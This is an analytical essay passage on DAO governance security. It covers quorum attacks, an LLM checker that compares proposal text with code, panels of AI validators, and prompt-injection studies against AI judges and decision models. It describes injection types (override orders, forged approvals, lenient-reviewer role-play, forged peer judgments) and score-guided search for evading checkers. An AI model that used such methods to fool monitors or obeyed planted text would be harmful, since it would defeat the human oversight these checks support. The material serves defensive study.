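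Raising the quorum is the simplest change, but it has the least predictable effect. To reach a share q of Beanstalk's voting power, an attacker had to deposit q / (1 − q) times what everyone else held. That is twice as much for two thirds and nine times as much for 90%. Wango and colleagues say the attacker held 80%, or four times as much as everyone else. Their figure should be treated with some caution, because they also say the voting took place off the blockchain, which the contract's code contradicts. If it is right, a 75% requirement would not have stopped the attacker, and a 90% requirement would have meant borrowing more than twice as much money.

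Honest members would rarely reach a 90% quorum. In the DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues analysed, members voted with only about 5% of all tokens on average in recent votes. A higher quorum at Synthetify would have forced the attacker to buy more tokens, which might have made the attack unprofitable. But since nobody else was voting, a higher quorum could also have left no one able to withdraw the remaining money.

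### Blocking a vote by staying away

Opponents can also use a quorum to defeat a proposal that most voters support. Suppose an organisation needs 40 votes for a quorum and a simple majority to pass a proposal. If 35 members vote yes and 10 vote no, turnout is 45 and the proposal passes. If the 10 opponents stay away, turnout is 35 and the proposal fails. Only six of them need to stay away, because that lowers turnout to 39.

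Opponents can block a proposal by not voting only if its supporters cannot meet the quorum by themselves. With 40 yes votes, the proposal passes whatever the opponents do. With 35, the vote meets the quorum only if opponents take part, so they do better by not voting. An observer cannot tell from low turnout whether the absent members were indifferent or opposed. Members who never vote make this tactic easier, because fewer opponents then have to stay away to keep turnout below the quorum.

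One remedy is to count only yes votes towards the quorum, as Compound does. If the organisation required 30 yes votes, the 35 supporters would win whether or not their opponents took part. If it required 40, the proposal would fail either way. Opponents no longer gain anything by not voting, though an attacker can still buy enough yes votes to meet the quorum.

### A quorum that changes during the vote

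*Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova, 2026) replaces the fixed quorum with a calculation about the people who have not voted yet. In its model, each of N voters is either for or against a proposal, and their votes arrive at random times before a deadline. The aim is to choose the side that most of the N voters support, with a penalty for each day of waiting.

The planner initially treats every possible number of supporters as equally likely. As votes arrive, it updates the probability that the leading side has a true majority. With seven voters and a count of 3 to 1, the trailing side can win only if all three remaining voters support it, and the probability that the leading side has the majority is 13/14. At 4 to 2, the lead is still two votes, but the majority is certain.

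The best rule therefore ends the vote when the lead is large enough for the current turnout and the time left. The exact rule has no simple formula, but Bhatt and colleagues give a close approximation. If s people have voted and the lead is d, the strength of the evidence is (d² / s) × N / (N − s). Voting ends when this number reaches a threshold, which falls to zero at the deadline.

Bhatt and colleagues tested their rule on Polkadot, a blockchain network whose token holders decide on spending and technical changes. Polkadot already uses a related rule, in which the required support and turnout fall over 28 days. Bhatt and colleagues set their own rule's values using the earlier half of the referendums, then applied it to 466 later ones. With an error tolerance of 2%, the rule ended the typical vote on about day 11, when 60% of the eventual voters had taken part, saving 15 days. The rule's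 decision differed from the majority at the deadline in 1.7% of referendums.

With the fitted values, a vote could end on day 11 if 117 accounts had voted and one side led by about 50. By day 25, with 156 votes, a lead of about 16 would be enough.

Polkadot weights votes by tokens and by how long voters agree to lock them, but the test counted each account once. The two methods give different winners in roughly 17% of referendums. The 1.7% error rate therefore measures how well early votes predict the final majority of accounts, not how often the new rule would match Polkadot's actual decisions.

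The model assumes honest turnout, treating each account as one voter with a fixed opinion and taking the timing of votes as given. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a minority could wait for the threshold to fall and then vote together to end the referendum in its favour, or that one side could vote early to shut out the other. With their fitted values, about 70 accounts voting the same way at the very start would end the vote. One person could control all of these accounts if the DAO did not check identities. Splitting tokens across accounts gives no advantage under Polkadot's token weighting, but the proposed rule would lose that protection if it counted accounts, as the test did.

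Under the rule, opponents could no longer block a proposal by staying away, because the side ahead at the deadline wins, however few people have voted. The rule would not have stopped the Synthetify attack, because the attacker was the only voter and a single yes vote would have passed the proposal.

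## An AI checker that compares a proposal's text with its code

A DAO can also lose its money in a vote that attackers have not packed with their own tokens. Members usually decide by reading a proposal's description, which may differ from its code, as it did at YAM. In *Mind the Gap*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this a description-execution mismatch. They built an AI checker to find mismatches while members can still vote no. The checker has to read the proposer's text, so a proposer can try to manipulate it as they would an AI delegate.

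Cai and colleagues judge that mismatches between a proposal's text and its code played a central part in 26 of 33 documented attacks on DAOs. Those 26 attacks caused losses of about $201 million. If that total includes Beanstalk's $182 million, most of it comes from an attack in which the attacker passed the proposal with borrowed money rather than by misleading members.

### The Pepe Cash proposal

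Pepe Cash is a DAO with its own token, PCASH. A member submitted a proposal whose description closely followed the description of an earlier, legitimate proposal. It said that members had already agreed on the chat service Discord to redistribute the tokens in a wallet called the Claim Safe. Two thirds of the tokens, or 4.026 trillion, would go to a marketing wallet, and the description gave that wallet's full address.

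The proposal passed, and its code sent 12.62 trillion tokens to a different address, which the proposer controlled. That was more than three times the amount stated in the description and, if its figures were right, about twice what the whole wallet held. The proceeds then went through Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from.

Members could have found both discrepancies before the vote, because the code contained the real address and amount. But the code was a long string of letters and digits that few members know how to decode. Voting websites did not help much. Snapshot shows the description and any code the proposer chooses to attach. Tally can also show a simulation result, but the proposer supplies it, and voters cannot confirm that it matches the code that will run.

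Cai and colleagues define a mismatch as an inconsistency between the behaviour a voter would expect after reading the description d, written φ(d), and the trace ψ(p), a record of what the proposal's code p does when it runs. A computer can find ψ(p) by running the code. Finding φ(d) means interpreting ordinary prose, which Cai and colleagues do with an LLM.

### Running the code before the vote ends

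A DAO's contracts normally run a proposal's code only after members have approved it, so the checker simulates the vote as well as the code. It first builds a profile of each DAO from the public record of earlier proposals, including who voted, how long each stage lasted and which commands the DAO uses to submit, vote on and execute a proposal.

When a new proposal is submitted, the checker copies the state of the Ethereum blockchain one block later, before anyone has voted. On this private copy, it moves the clock forward to the start of voting and casts yes votes from the addresses of past voters. It then moves the clock past the deadline and any time lock, and executes the proposal's code. The raw trace of this execution is long, so the checker removes steps that only read data, steps that mostly duplicate others and steps that belong to the simulation itself. This leaves a list of actions,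 such as a token transfer or a change of administrator.

This worked for 332 of 358 active DAOs and for 9,098 of their 10,190 executed proposals. It failed when the code would not run on the copy or needed unavailable outside data, or when the DAO had unusual voting rules. The checker covers only Ethereum DAOs with a common type of voting contract, so it could not have examined the proposals at Synthetify, which ran on Solana.

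A simulation also shows only what the code would do at the time of the check. Neodyme explains that in a May 2023 attack on Tornado Cash's own DAO, the proposer claimed that the code had the same logic as an earlier proposal but had made the code replaceable. A simulation at submission could have run the harmless version. Repeating the simulation shortly before execution would narrow this gap, though an attacker might still replace the code after the last check.

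### A quotation for every action

Ma and colleagues had already tried to compare descriptions with code using conventional language processing. Their program split a description into sentences, picked out those about the code and reduced each to an action, a target and a parameter. Cai and colleagues argue that descriptions vary too much between DAOs for fixed rules to work well, so they use an LLM.

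The simplest way to use an AI checker is to give it the proposal's description and list of actions, then ask whether the code does anything malicious or hidden. Cai and colleagues instead require the model to take the actions one at a time and quote the words in the description that justify each. If it finds none, it marks the action as undescribed. This prevents the model from approving a proposal just because the description seems reasonable as a whole.

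A vague sentence in the description can still defeat this method. Cai and colleagues give the example of a proposal to pay for marketing at a conference, whose code also transfers ownership of a contract to someone else. At first, the model found nothing in the description to justify the transfer. After they added a general statement that some management responsibilities might change, the model quoted it and accepted the transfer.

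They therefore added a stricter rule for high-risk actions, which include moving tokens, changing owners, granting special permissions and replacing a contract's code. For these, the quotation must contain an explicit address, an amount or a named operation. The sentence about responsibilities fails because it does not specify who will receive control or what they will control. The model must also check that each quotation appears word for word in the description and fits the proposal's stated purpose.

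The Pepe Cash description would pass a carelessly written version of this rule because it gives an explicit address and an exact amount. To catch the theft, the model has to detect that both are wrong. Once the model had found the relevant sentence, ordinary code could compare the addresses and amounts exactly, which would be safer than relying on the model to compare two long strings of characters.

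### One verdict or many

Cai and colleagues compared the methods on 144 proposals that people had labelled. OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged 46.6% of the mismatched proposals (its recall) when asked for one overall verdict. Asking for a quotation for each action raised recall to 83.0%, and adding the stricter rule raised it to 100%. With that rule, 79.3% of the proposals it flagged were mismatched (its precision).

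They repeated the comparison, without the stricter rule, on seven other models.

| Model | Recall, one verdict | Recall, action by action | Precision, one verdict | Precision, action by action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 83.0% | 61.2% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.1% | 85.7% | 74.1% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 98.9% | 71.5% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 64.8% | 92.0% | 70.4% | 76.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.8% | 98.5% | 72.3% | 68.3% |
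| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.4% | 93.7% | 72.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 35.1% | 85.7% | 79.0% | 81.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 54.0% | 92.0% | 75.9% | 62.0% |

Recall rose for every model. Newer models were not reliably better at giving one verdict, and Claude Fable 5, one of the newest of the eight, had the lowest recall on that task.

The sample makes some of these figures look better than they are. GPT-4o's percentages imply that 88 of the 144 proposals were mismatched, so a program that flagged every proposal would have 100% recall and 61% precision. GPT-5's results with the action-by-action method are almost the same, consistent with flagging 143 of the 144 proposals, and Kimi K3 was not much more selective. Five of the eight models improved in both precision and recall, which is better evidence that the method helps. GPT-4o's precision improved the most, since its single verdicts had been no more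 precise than flagging proposals at random.

Cai and colleagues also tested running the check several times and taking the majority answer. Recall was 93.2% with one run and 97.7% with three or more. The finished system uses five runs, which cost about $0.08 per proposal with GPT-4o.

### Accuracy on 3,864 past proposals

The larger test used 3,864 executed proposals from Tally. Two specialists labelled them independently and agreed on 98.5%, and a third helped settle the rest. They judged 893 proposals to be mismatched. The full system caught about 880 of these (98.3% recall) and missed about 15, with about 200 false alarms (81.7% precision). Without the stricter rule, it missed about 157 (82.4% recall), and the number of false alarms was nearly unchanged.

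The specialists called a proposal mismatched if it contained any action that its description didn't mention or imply. The checker applies almost the same test, so its high score shows that an LLM can apply this rule much as specialists do. But many proposals that break the rule are honest ones with poor descriptions. Cai and colleagues count a mismatch as malicious only if the undisclosed action is high-risk and the description actively obscures or contradicts it. They found 69 malicious proposals and 475 that they call irresponsible.

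Some of Cai and colleagues' counts are hard to reconcile. They say the 69 and the 475 come from sorting the 893 mismatched proposals, but the two add up to only 544. They also give 544 as the number of mismatches that people confirmed in a separate scan of 10,190 executed proposals. That scan flagged only 671 proposals, a much lower rate than in the labelled set. Until someone explains the differences, the accuracy figures are best read as approximate.

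Some of the malicious labels are also doubtful. Cai and colleagues present a proposal at Fei, also known as Tribe DAO, as an attempt to take over the organisation. The description announced the sale of 34,038 vlAURA, a locked token, for 94,000 DAI, a dollar-pegged digital currency. It did not mention that the code changed the administrator of a contract.

But Tribe DAO was closing down and selling its assets at the time. A vote listed by Goverland, a website that tracks DAO votes, proposed inviting offers for Tribe's vlAURA and several other holdings. MatthewGraham (2022), in *[ARC] Purchase vlAURA from Tribe DAO*, suggested that Aave buy the same 34,038 tokens. He wrote that Tribe's developers would complete the sale by making the new owner the contract's administrator. Handing over the contract was a way to sell the tokens before they unlocked in November.

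Cai and colleagues also classify a similar proposal as malicious. Tally's *TIP-121c* (2022) proposed selling Tribe's veBAL, a locked holding, to Aave Companies. *OIP-115*, a proposal by Olympus DAO, another possible buyer, noted that nobody could transfer the veBAL itself but that Tribe could transfer ownership of the contract controlling it. The description of *TIP-121c* said that Aave Companies would confirm it could use the contracts holding the veBAL before Tribe received the first payment.

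The checker was right to flag the two sales if their descriptions left out the change of administrator, but that omission would not prove that either sale was an attack. The sale documents suggest a planned handover, while Cai and colleagues say that the projects concerned confirmed nine of the malicious cases, including the vlAURA sale. The forum posts alone cannot resolve this because they do not show who controlled the new administrator's address.

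### Attackers who study the checker

The people who wrote these past proposals had no reason to write for an AI checker, so Cai and colleagues also tested the checker against deliberate evasion, in three trials of four rounds each. In every round, GPT-4o rewrote 84 malicious descriptions to get them past the checker, while the harmful code stayed the same. A second model then used the successful evasions to write new rules for the checker.

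One version of the attacker had the checker's exact instructions and its list of high-risk actions. The other knew only the general method, as a reader of the paper would. The defence stopped about 70% of attempts by the first attacker and 80% by the second, and these rates changed little from round to round.

An attempt counted as defended if the checker flagged it or if the high-risk recipient or amount was apparent to a simulated voter. The second condition is reasonable because a description that openly reveals a theft deceives no one. But the simulated voter compared the description with the true list of actions, which the voters at Pepe Cash did not have. The checker alone may have caught fewer than 70% to 80% of the attempts, and real voters would be less likely to notice the ones it missed unless their voting website showed them the simulation.

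GPT-4o played the attacker, the checker and the simulated voter, which Cai and colleagues describe as giving the attacker the same ability as the checker. An attacker in late 2026 could use a much stronger model, and a DAO could upgrade its checker too, but these trials do not show which side would gain more. Because one model filled every role, the attacker, checker and voter may also share blind spots.

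The automatically written rules did not help on new cases. Cai and colleagues split the 84 proposals in half, had the second model add rules to the checker using one half, and tested both versions on the other. The original checker defended against 77.8% of attacks by the fully informed attacker, and the version with extra rules against 66.7%. They conclude that the protection comes mainly from requiring specific evidence for every action, because an attacker can find a way around any rule. That is plausible, but the second model may just have written poor rules. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not rule out a better automated defender.

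With a defence rate of 80% per attempt, more than 20% of attackers could also succeed, because each can try repeatedly. Cai and colleagues have published the checker's code and instructions, and a check costs a few cents, so a proposer can test many drafts in private and submit only one that passes. If each draft had an independent one-in-five chance of getting through, an attacker with five drafts would have a 67% chance that at least one would work. This is only an illustration, since real drafts are not independent and some thefts may be very hard to disguise. Still, the ability to test drafts is a reason to doubt the suggestion by Cai and colleagues that a realistic proposer would face the full 98.3% recall, because that figure comes from descriptions that nobody had tested against the checker.

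### Instructions hidden in a description

Cai and colleagues tested prompt injection separately from the adaptive trials, in which the attacker disguised what the code did. They added four types of text to malicious descriptions: a direct order to override the checker's task, a forged approval from a security council, a false claim that all the actions had authorisation, and a role-play that cast the model as a lenient reviewer.

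The most effective of the four injection types changed an unprotected checker's verdict to "consistent" in 60% of cases, and at least one type worked in 68%. Cai and colleagues then placed the description between markers that identify it as untrusted and instructed the model to treat everything between them as data. Successful injections fell to 4% (a single case), and the finished system uses this protection.

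One case was 4% of the sample, so there were only about 25 cases, and the true success rate could be as high as 20%. The four types of text were fixed in advance, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who revises the text after each failure. The markers and the instruction, like role labels, cannot guarantee that the model will treat the description as data.

The action-by-action method allows stronger protection because the simulation produces the list of actions, and nothing in the description can remove one. Ordinary code could require an answer for every action and reject any quotation that does not appear in the description. Cai and colleagues ask the model to check the quotations, but code could check them exactly and would not be affected by planted instructions. An attacker could still persuade the model that a real sentence justifies an action when it does not, but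 a reviewer would then see the action and the sentence side by side.

### Why people review the flags

Cai and colleagues intend the checker for voting websites and security firms, which would send flagged proposals to human reviewers instead of letting the checker accept or reject proposals by itself. They set it to miss as few mismatches as possible, because a missed theft can empty a treasury irreversibly, while a false alarm only takes some of a reviewer's time. About one flag in five is false, and lowering that share would have made the checker miss more mismatches.

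At the rates measured on the labelled set, blocking every proposal the checker flagged would stop about 7% of those with accurate descriptions. It would also stop many of those with merely careless descriptions, and probably asset sales like Tribe's. A reviewer could ask the proposer who controls the new administrator's address, or look for earlier discussion of the sale, but the checker can do neither because it is given only the description and the actions.

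How much work this creates for reviewers is uncertain. The checker flagged roughly 1,070 of the 3,864 proposals in the labelled set, or 28%, but only 7% in the larger scan. Only about a tenth of the flags in that scan were on proposals that Cai and colleagues considered malicious. They think the other flags are still useful, because vague descriptions get members used to approving proposals on trust. But a reviewer who finds that nine out of ten flags involve no attack may start approving flagged proposals without looking closely. An attacker could exploit this by making a harmful proposal look like another careless one.

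Reviewers also need access to the code. A proposal at ENS, a DAO that manages readable names for blockchain addresses, would make the DAO's voting website display the complete encoded instructions for each action before anyone submits them. Delegates could then copy the instructions into an independent checking tool. Cai and colleagues similarly recommend that DAOs require a reproducible simulation before every vote. They also suggest mandatory review stages and minimum discussion periods for proposals that could do serious harm.

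Someone has to pay for the reviewers. A voting website would be a natural place for them, but Tally, which supplied the proposals for the accuracy test, is closing because its owners could not build a viable business. A security firm could do the work for a large DAO. Small or abandoned DAOs are less likely to have the money for it, although they have the fewest members checking proposals.

A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. At another DAO, Aggregated Finance, a proposal to transfer 90 ether (Ethereum's currency) passed even though its description was only the letter "a". Any member who opened it could have seen that something was wrong. By contrast, Risy DAO's administrators paid Cai and colleagues a bounty for reporting a problem and promptly changed the DAO's governance system.

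Even attentive members may be unable to act on a warning if the attacker already has enough votes. Cai and colleagues assume that attackers cannot get around quorums, voting thresholds or time locks, so their analysis excludes attacks like the one on Beanstalk. If that assumption fails, a warning can prevent the theft only if it reaches someone who can cancel the proposal.

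## Panels of AI models that approve by vote

Requiring several models to approve a proposal before anyone carries it out can make an AI checker harder to fool. The checker that Cai and colleagues built takes the majority of five answers from one model, whereas a panel gives a vote to each of several validators, which may run on different models. A panel helps only if a text that misleads one validator usually fails to mislead the others.

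*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (SQA; He and Yu, 2026) sets out a detailed design for such a panel. It is meant for AI agents that manage cloud computing systems, where one bad command can destroy a company's data. A DAO could use the same procedure to decide whether a proposal's code runs, but He and Yu tested only a prototype for computer infrastructure.

### From proposal to action

In one example, an AI agent has to free some disk space. It finds a folder of "active" backups, misunderstands the word, and decides to delete the only copies the company could use to restore its database. The agent has permission to delete files and the command is valid, so ordinary access controls would allow the deletion.

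Under SQA, the agent must submit a contract instead of running the command itself. The contract lists the changes the agent wants and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, such as that a usable backup exists. The agent attaches an evidence chain, which records the logs and measurements it read, the output of its tools, and its reasons.

The control system scores the stakes of a change from 0 to 1, based on how much it affects, how much authority it needs, whether it can be reversed and how sensitive the data is. Missing or stale evidence raises the score. Changes with higher scores need more validators and must meet a stricter threshold. In the prototype's tests, panels had two, four or seven members.

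Each validator has a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, which determines its instructions and which parts of the system's current state it sees. All validators receive the same contract and evidence chain. They run in isolation, cannot change anything, and return signed votes.

An approval counts for w × c, where w is the validator's authority on the subject and c is an assurance score. The control system calculates c largely from the validator's past accuracy, because a model's own stated confidence is unreliable. The sum of the approvals must reach a threshold. If every validator had a w of 1 and a c of 0.9, and the threshold were 2.5, three approvals would pass the proposal with 2.7 and two would fall short with 1.8. A rejection subtracts nothing, so it has the same effect as an abstention unless the validator's role carries a veto. Another rule limits the correlation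 between any two panel members' past errors.

The final gate is the only component that can make the change. It reruns the panel selection so that nobody can substitute validators more likely to approve. It then checks the signatures and the count, and confirms that the votes refer to this contract, this evidence and the current state of the system, so an attacker cannot reuse an old approval or alter the command after the vote. He and Yu argue that no change can pass without a valid approval, provided that the gate and its keys are secure. But if injected text causes enough validators to approve, their signatures are genuine and the gate lets the change through.

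### Text that reaches every validator

The threat model covers an attacker who takes over the proposing agent, plants instructions in something the agent reads, falsifies the system's measurements, or plants text in the contract or evidence to influence the validators. An outsider whose message ends up in an error log could reach the whole panel, because the agent's evidence chain includes the logs it read.

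He and Yu propose three defences against injected text. Validators receive the proposal as data in labelled fields, markers separate that data from their instructions, and the mix of models and roles makes it less likely that one text misleads every validator. They report no injection tests of these defences. The labelled fields can still contain free text, such as log entries and the agent's reasons, and the markers are similar to those Cai and colleagues tried on about 25 cases. How well the third defence works depends on how often the same text misleads different models. He and Yu acknowledge that injection remains a risk.

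They also argue that one compromised validator cannot meet the threshold alone. The threshold limits the effect of an attack on a single validator, but not of a text that influences several. An outsider who wants to block a proposal may also need to mislead only one validator, if that validator's role carries a veto.

### What the prototype's tests measured

He and Yu generated 500 scenarios from templates and labelled them safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They used 100 of these to set the validators' weights and other values. The main results come from 250 safe and 120 unsafe scenarios from the remaining 400, each run five times.

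| Method | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules in code | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Proposing agent checks itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full SQA | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| SQA without the diversity rules | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| SQA without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| SQA with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 trials. This is a large improvement, but the comparison favours SQA. The one-model panel used a compact model, while the full design could also use two of the strongest general-purpose models, so better models may account for some of the difference. The single agent reviewed its own proposal, and He and Yu did not test one strong model as an independent reviewer. The result for generic roles suggests that telling each validator what to look for mattered a great deal, even on a panel with mixed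 models.

He and Yu also resampled recorded votes at different levels of correlation to estimate what would happen if validators erred together more often. SQA's rate of unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with no correlation to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% at full correlation. The resampling tests the counting rule but doesn't show how correlated the validators would be under attack. The rule that limits correlation has the same weakness because it relies on mistakes the validators made on ordinary scenarios.

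### The limit on faulty members

SQA borrows the word "quorum" from distributed computing, the study of computers that must act together even though some may fail. A faulty member is called Byzantine if it may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different members. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2026) covers the classic result that 3f + 1 members can reach agreement even if f of them are Byzantine.

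A common version of the rule requires 2f + 1 votes for a decision, because f members might never answer. Any two sets of 2f + 1 voters share at least f + 1 members, at least one of whom is sound. That member would not vote for two conflicting decisions, so the group cannot make both. With four members and one faulty, a decision needs three votes, and any two groups of three share at least two members.

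He and Yu's SQA paper describes the classical theory as assuming that members fail independently. Their follow-up, *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), states the assumption more accurately as a limit of f faulty members, who may collude freely. That limit is reasonable when an attacker has to break into each computer separately, but much less so when all the panel's members read the same proposal, because one injected text could mislead them all at once. Adding members would not help if the text misled them too.

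The 3f + 1 rule also protects agreement among validators but does not ensure that their judgement is good. A validator that sincerely approves a harmful proposal has followed the voting procedure. He and Yu prove that no rule based only on votes can guarantee a sound decision unless something limits the validators' shared errors or checks the proposal independently. A panel that is right and one that is wrong could cast the same votes, so such a rule cannot distinguish them.

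### Five validators and three approvals

Suppose a panel has five validators and needs three approvals, and a harmful proposal misleads each validator 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three approve is:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The panel therefore fails 5.8% of the time if its five validators err independently, and 20% of the time, the same as one validator, if they all err together. Requiring all five approvals would cut the failure rate to 0.03% with independent errors but would not change it with shared ones.

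A panel may fall between these extremes. Suppose 10% of harmful proposals mislead every validator, while the rest mislead each validator independently about 11% of the time. Each validator still errs 20% of the time overall, but the panel fails 11.0% of the time. Expanding it to nine validators and requiring five approvals lowers that only to 10.1%. If errors were fully independent, the larger panel would fail 2.0% of the time. The failure rate in this example cannot fall below 10%, because voting cannot correct an error that every validator makes. He and Yu prove the general form of this limit.

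An attacker can test different texts beforehand and submit one that misleads every model. Researchers He and Yu warn that failure rates averaged over ordinary cases no longer hold when an adversary chooses the case.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Even without an attacker, models from different companies make many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent.

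Kohli calculates the effective number of independent votes in a panel of k models as k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between the models' errors. The panel of nine models had a correlation of 0.391, which made it equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the number above about 2.6. The majority vote was correct on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

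*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found a similar pattern on legal questions. When models erred, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Replacing a panel's weaker members with stronger ones could therefore make its votes less independent.

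These results concern mistakes that models make without being attacked. Models that misread the same legal question may still react differently to an injected instruction, so a panel's resistance to injection needs its own test.

### Injected text against a panel

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) reports attacks on models that graded text, code and answers. An attack counted as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. The strongest method repeatedly revised the attack text in response to a model's feedback. When the attack was in the submitted material, where an outsider would put it, it succeeded 53.2% of the time on average. Against panels of mixed models, the same method succeeded 26.8% of the time with five members and 19.3% with seven.

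Maloyan and Namiot report that panels of mixed models resisted prompt injection significantly better than panels with one architecture. Voting alone cannot easily explain the improvement, because a text with an independent 53% chance of misleading each of five models would have about a 56% chance of misleading a majority.

A more likely explanation is that many of the texts worked on one model but not on the others. In separate tests, texts developed against freely downloadable models succeeded against commercial ones 35.2% of the time. If that is why the panels did better, an attacker who could revise a text by testing it on the whole panel might succeed much more than 26.8% of the time. Maloyan and Namiot do not report such a test.

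Maloyan and Namiot also name only five models and don't explain which models made up the seven-member panels. The commercial models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that panels from one model family gain much less protection, but its attack figures match Maloyan and Namiot's, so it probably describes the same experiment.

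### Members who influence one another

SQA's validators vote without seeing one another's answers. If models can see one another's judgements, an attacker can forge one. In *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026), between 17.1% and 47.9% of forgeries succeeded, depending on which of seven models was targeted. Checking each claimed judgement against the panel's actual majority blocked 84.9% of the forgeries and wrongly flagged 4.9% of genuine, correct statements. This check could also catch false claims in a proposal that other validators have approved it, but it depends on most of the panel being right.

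Experimental results differ on how much damage malicious members can do in a discussion. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) asked groups of models to settle on a number when none had a preference about which, and a single malicious member was enough to make agreement collapse. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) gave groups school maths problems and found that they could maintain consensus even when six of seven members were malicious.

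The difference may come from the tasks. A model can solve a maths problem itself and ignore bad advice, but it cannot work out an arbitrary number without listening to the others. Judging a proposal probably falls between the two, depending on how much of it a validator can check itself.

### Different models or different evidence

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, compared the benefit of using a second model with that of using a second source of evidence. An agent proposed an action, such as restarting a job or changing someone's access, and two validators both had to approve it. The first always read data from the same underlying source as the agent. The second used either the same model or a different one, and read either that source or a separately maintained copy. The percentages below are the shares of 849 unsafe proposals that each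 pair approved.

| Second validator | Shared source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Using an independent source helped far more than using a different model. The second model helped partly because it tended to reject good proposals as well. With an independent source, the pair of different models completed 27.5% of tasks safely, compared with 45.3% for the same model voting twice. When every source was faulty, even the most diverse pair approved 41.4% of unsafe proposals.

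The faults in this experiment were mostly stale or incomplete data, not planted text, and both validators were small models. In a separate test on financial tables, the independent source gave no advantage, apparently because the models were poor at the task. Still, the main result suggests that a panel could limit injection by having at least one validator judge the action from records that the proposer and outsiders cannot edit, without reading the proposer's reasons. SQA already fetches the system's current state separately, but it also shows every validator the shared evidence.

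Zheng and colleagues also tested what happens when the facts change between the vote and the action. In 36 such trials, every method that relied only on validators carried out the same 12 unsafe actions. Ordinary code that checked all the required conditions at the moment of execution carried out no unsafe actions in 216 trials, including those 36. It also completed 81% of tasks safely, more than any panel. Zheng and colleagues recommend using code wherever it can express the whole condition. A panel is more useful for questions that code cannot settle, such as whether a description is fair, but its validators then have to read the proposer's text.

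## Decision services that return a score to the person being judged

In He and Yu's design, validators send their votes to a control system, and the proposer need not learn how close the result was. Some decision services do tell applicants how close they came, by returning a score. Suppose a service approves an application when its probability of "approve" is above 0.5, and a first draft gets 0.20. The applicant tries four edits, which get 0.18, 0.20, 0.31 and 0.24. If the service returned only its decision, the applicant would see four identical rejections. With the scores, the applicant can see that the third edit helped most, keep it and try four more changes from there. The applicant can do this without knowing how the model works.

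Services like this can run on decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and give a probability for each instead of writing text. The best known is Jev, made by TypeSafe AI. Businesses use these probabilities as scores, acting automatically on high-probability answers and sending the rest to a human reviewer. The model returns the scores to whoever calls it. The person being judged sees them if the operator shares them, or can get similar ones by paying for access to the same model and submitting the same question.

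### Sixteen tasks in JevBreak

In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) attacked seven decision models, including two versions of Jev and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. They used 240 records from 16 tasks, such as choosing which team should handle a complaint, deciding whether a comment is toxic and judging whether a password found in public code is real. The adversary controls one field of the record, such as the text of the complaint, and can only add to the end of it. The question, the list of answers and the other fields stay the same. Birur and colleagues tried to force every wrong answer on every record, which gave 990 targets per model.

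They first sent nine fixed texts, once each, then ran a search guided by the returned probabilities. A language model wrote candidate passages of four types: a false end to the document, a claim of authority, an assertion that the wanted answer was correct, and an instruction. The search combined these passages, kept the five best-scoring combinations, rewrote the parts that helped and replaced those that did not. It could use up to 256 queries per target. The table includes only decisions that the attacked model got right before the attack.

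| Model | Fixed texts (average) | Score-guided search | Records where every wrong answer could be forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 6.3% | 31.6% | 20.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.5% | 36.6% | 21.9% |
| strands-2B | 8.8% | 57.3% | 39.6% |
| clef | 16.1% | 69.1% | 37.6% |
| decider-4b | 9.9% | 78.9% | 58.5% |
| gpt-6-luna | 20.9% | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 33.1% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

A successful attack took a median of 17 to 72 queries, depending on the model. The whole search against all seven models cost $32.27.

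Rounding the probabilities did not stop the search. An unlikely answer may show as 0.00 in draft after draft, so the search uses the leading answer's probability instead. A fall from 0.93 to 0.71 means the draft is weakening the leading answer, even though the decision has not changed.

The results also help show whether attacks succeed because of planted orders or false claims, which Hall's experiment left open. A bare order to choose the wrong answer worked on gpt-6-luna 1.2% of the time. Adding a false record that someone had already approved that answer raised the success rate to 68.2%. About half of the successful texts against gpt-6-luna and the two Jev models contained no order.

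### How much the scores contribute

The gap between the first two columns of the table overstates the value of the scores, because the search also used tailored text and many more tries. Birur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat the search with the scores hidden.

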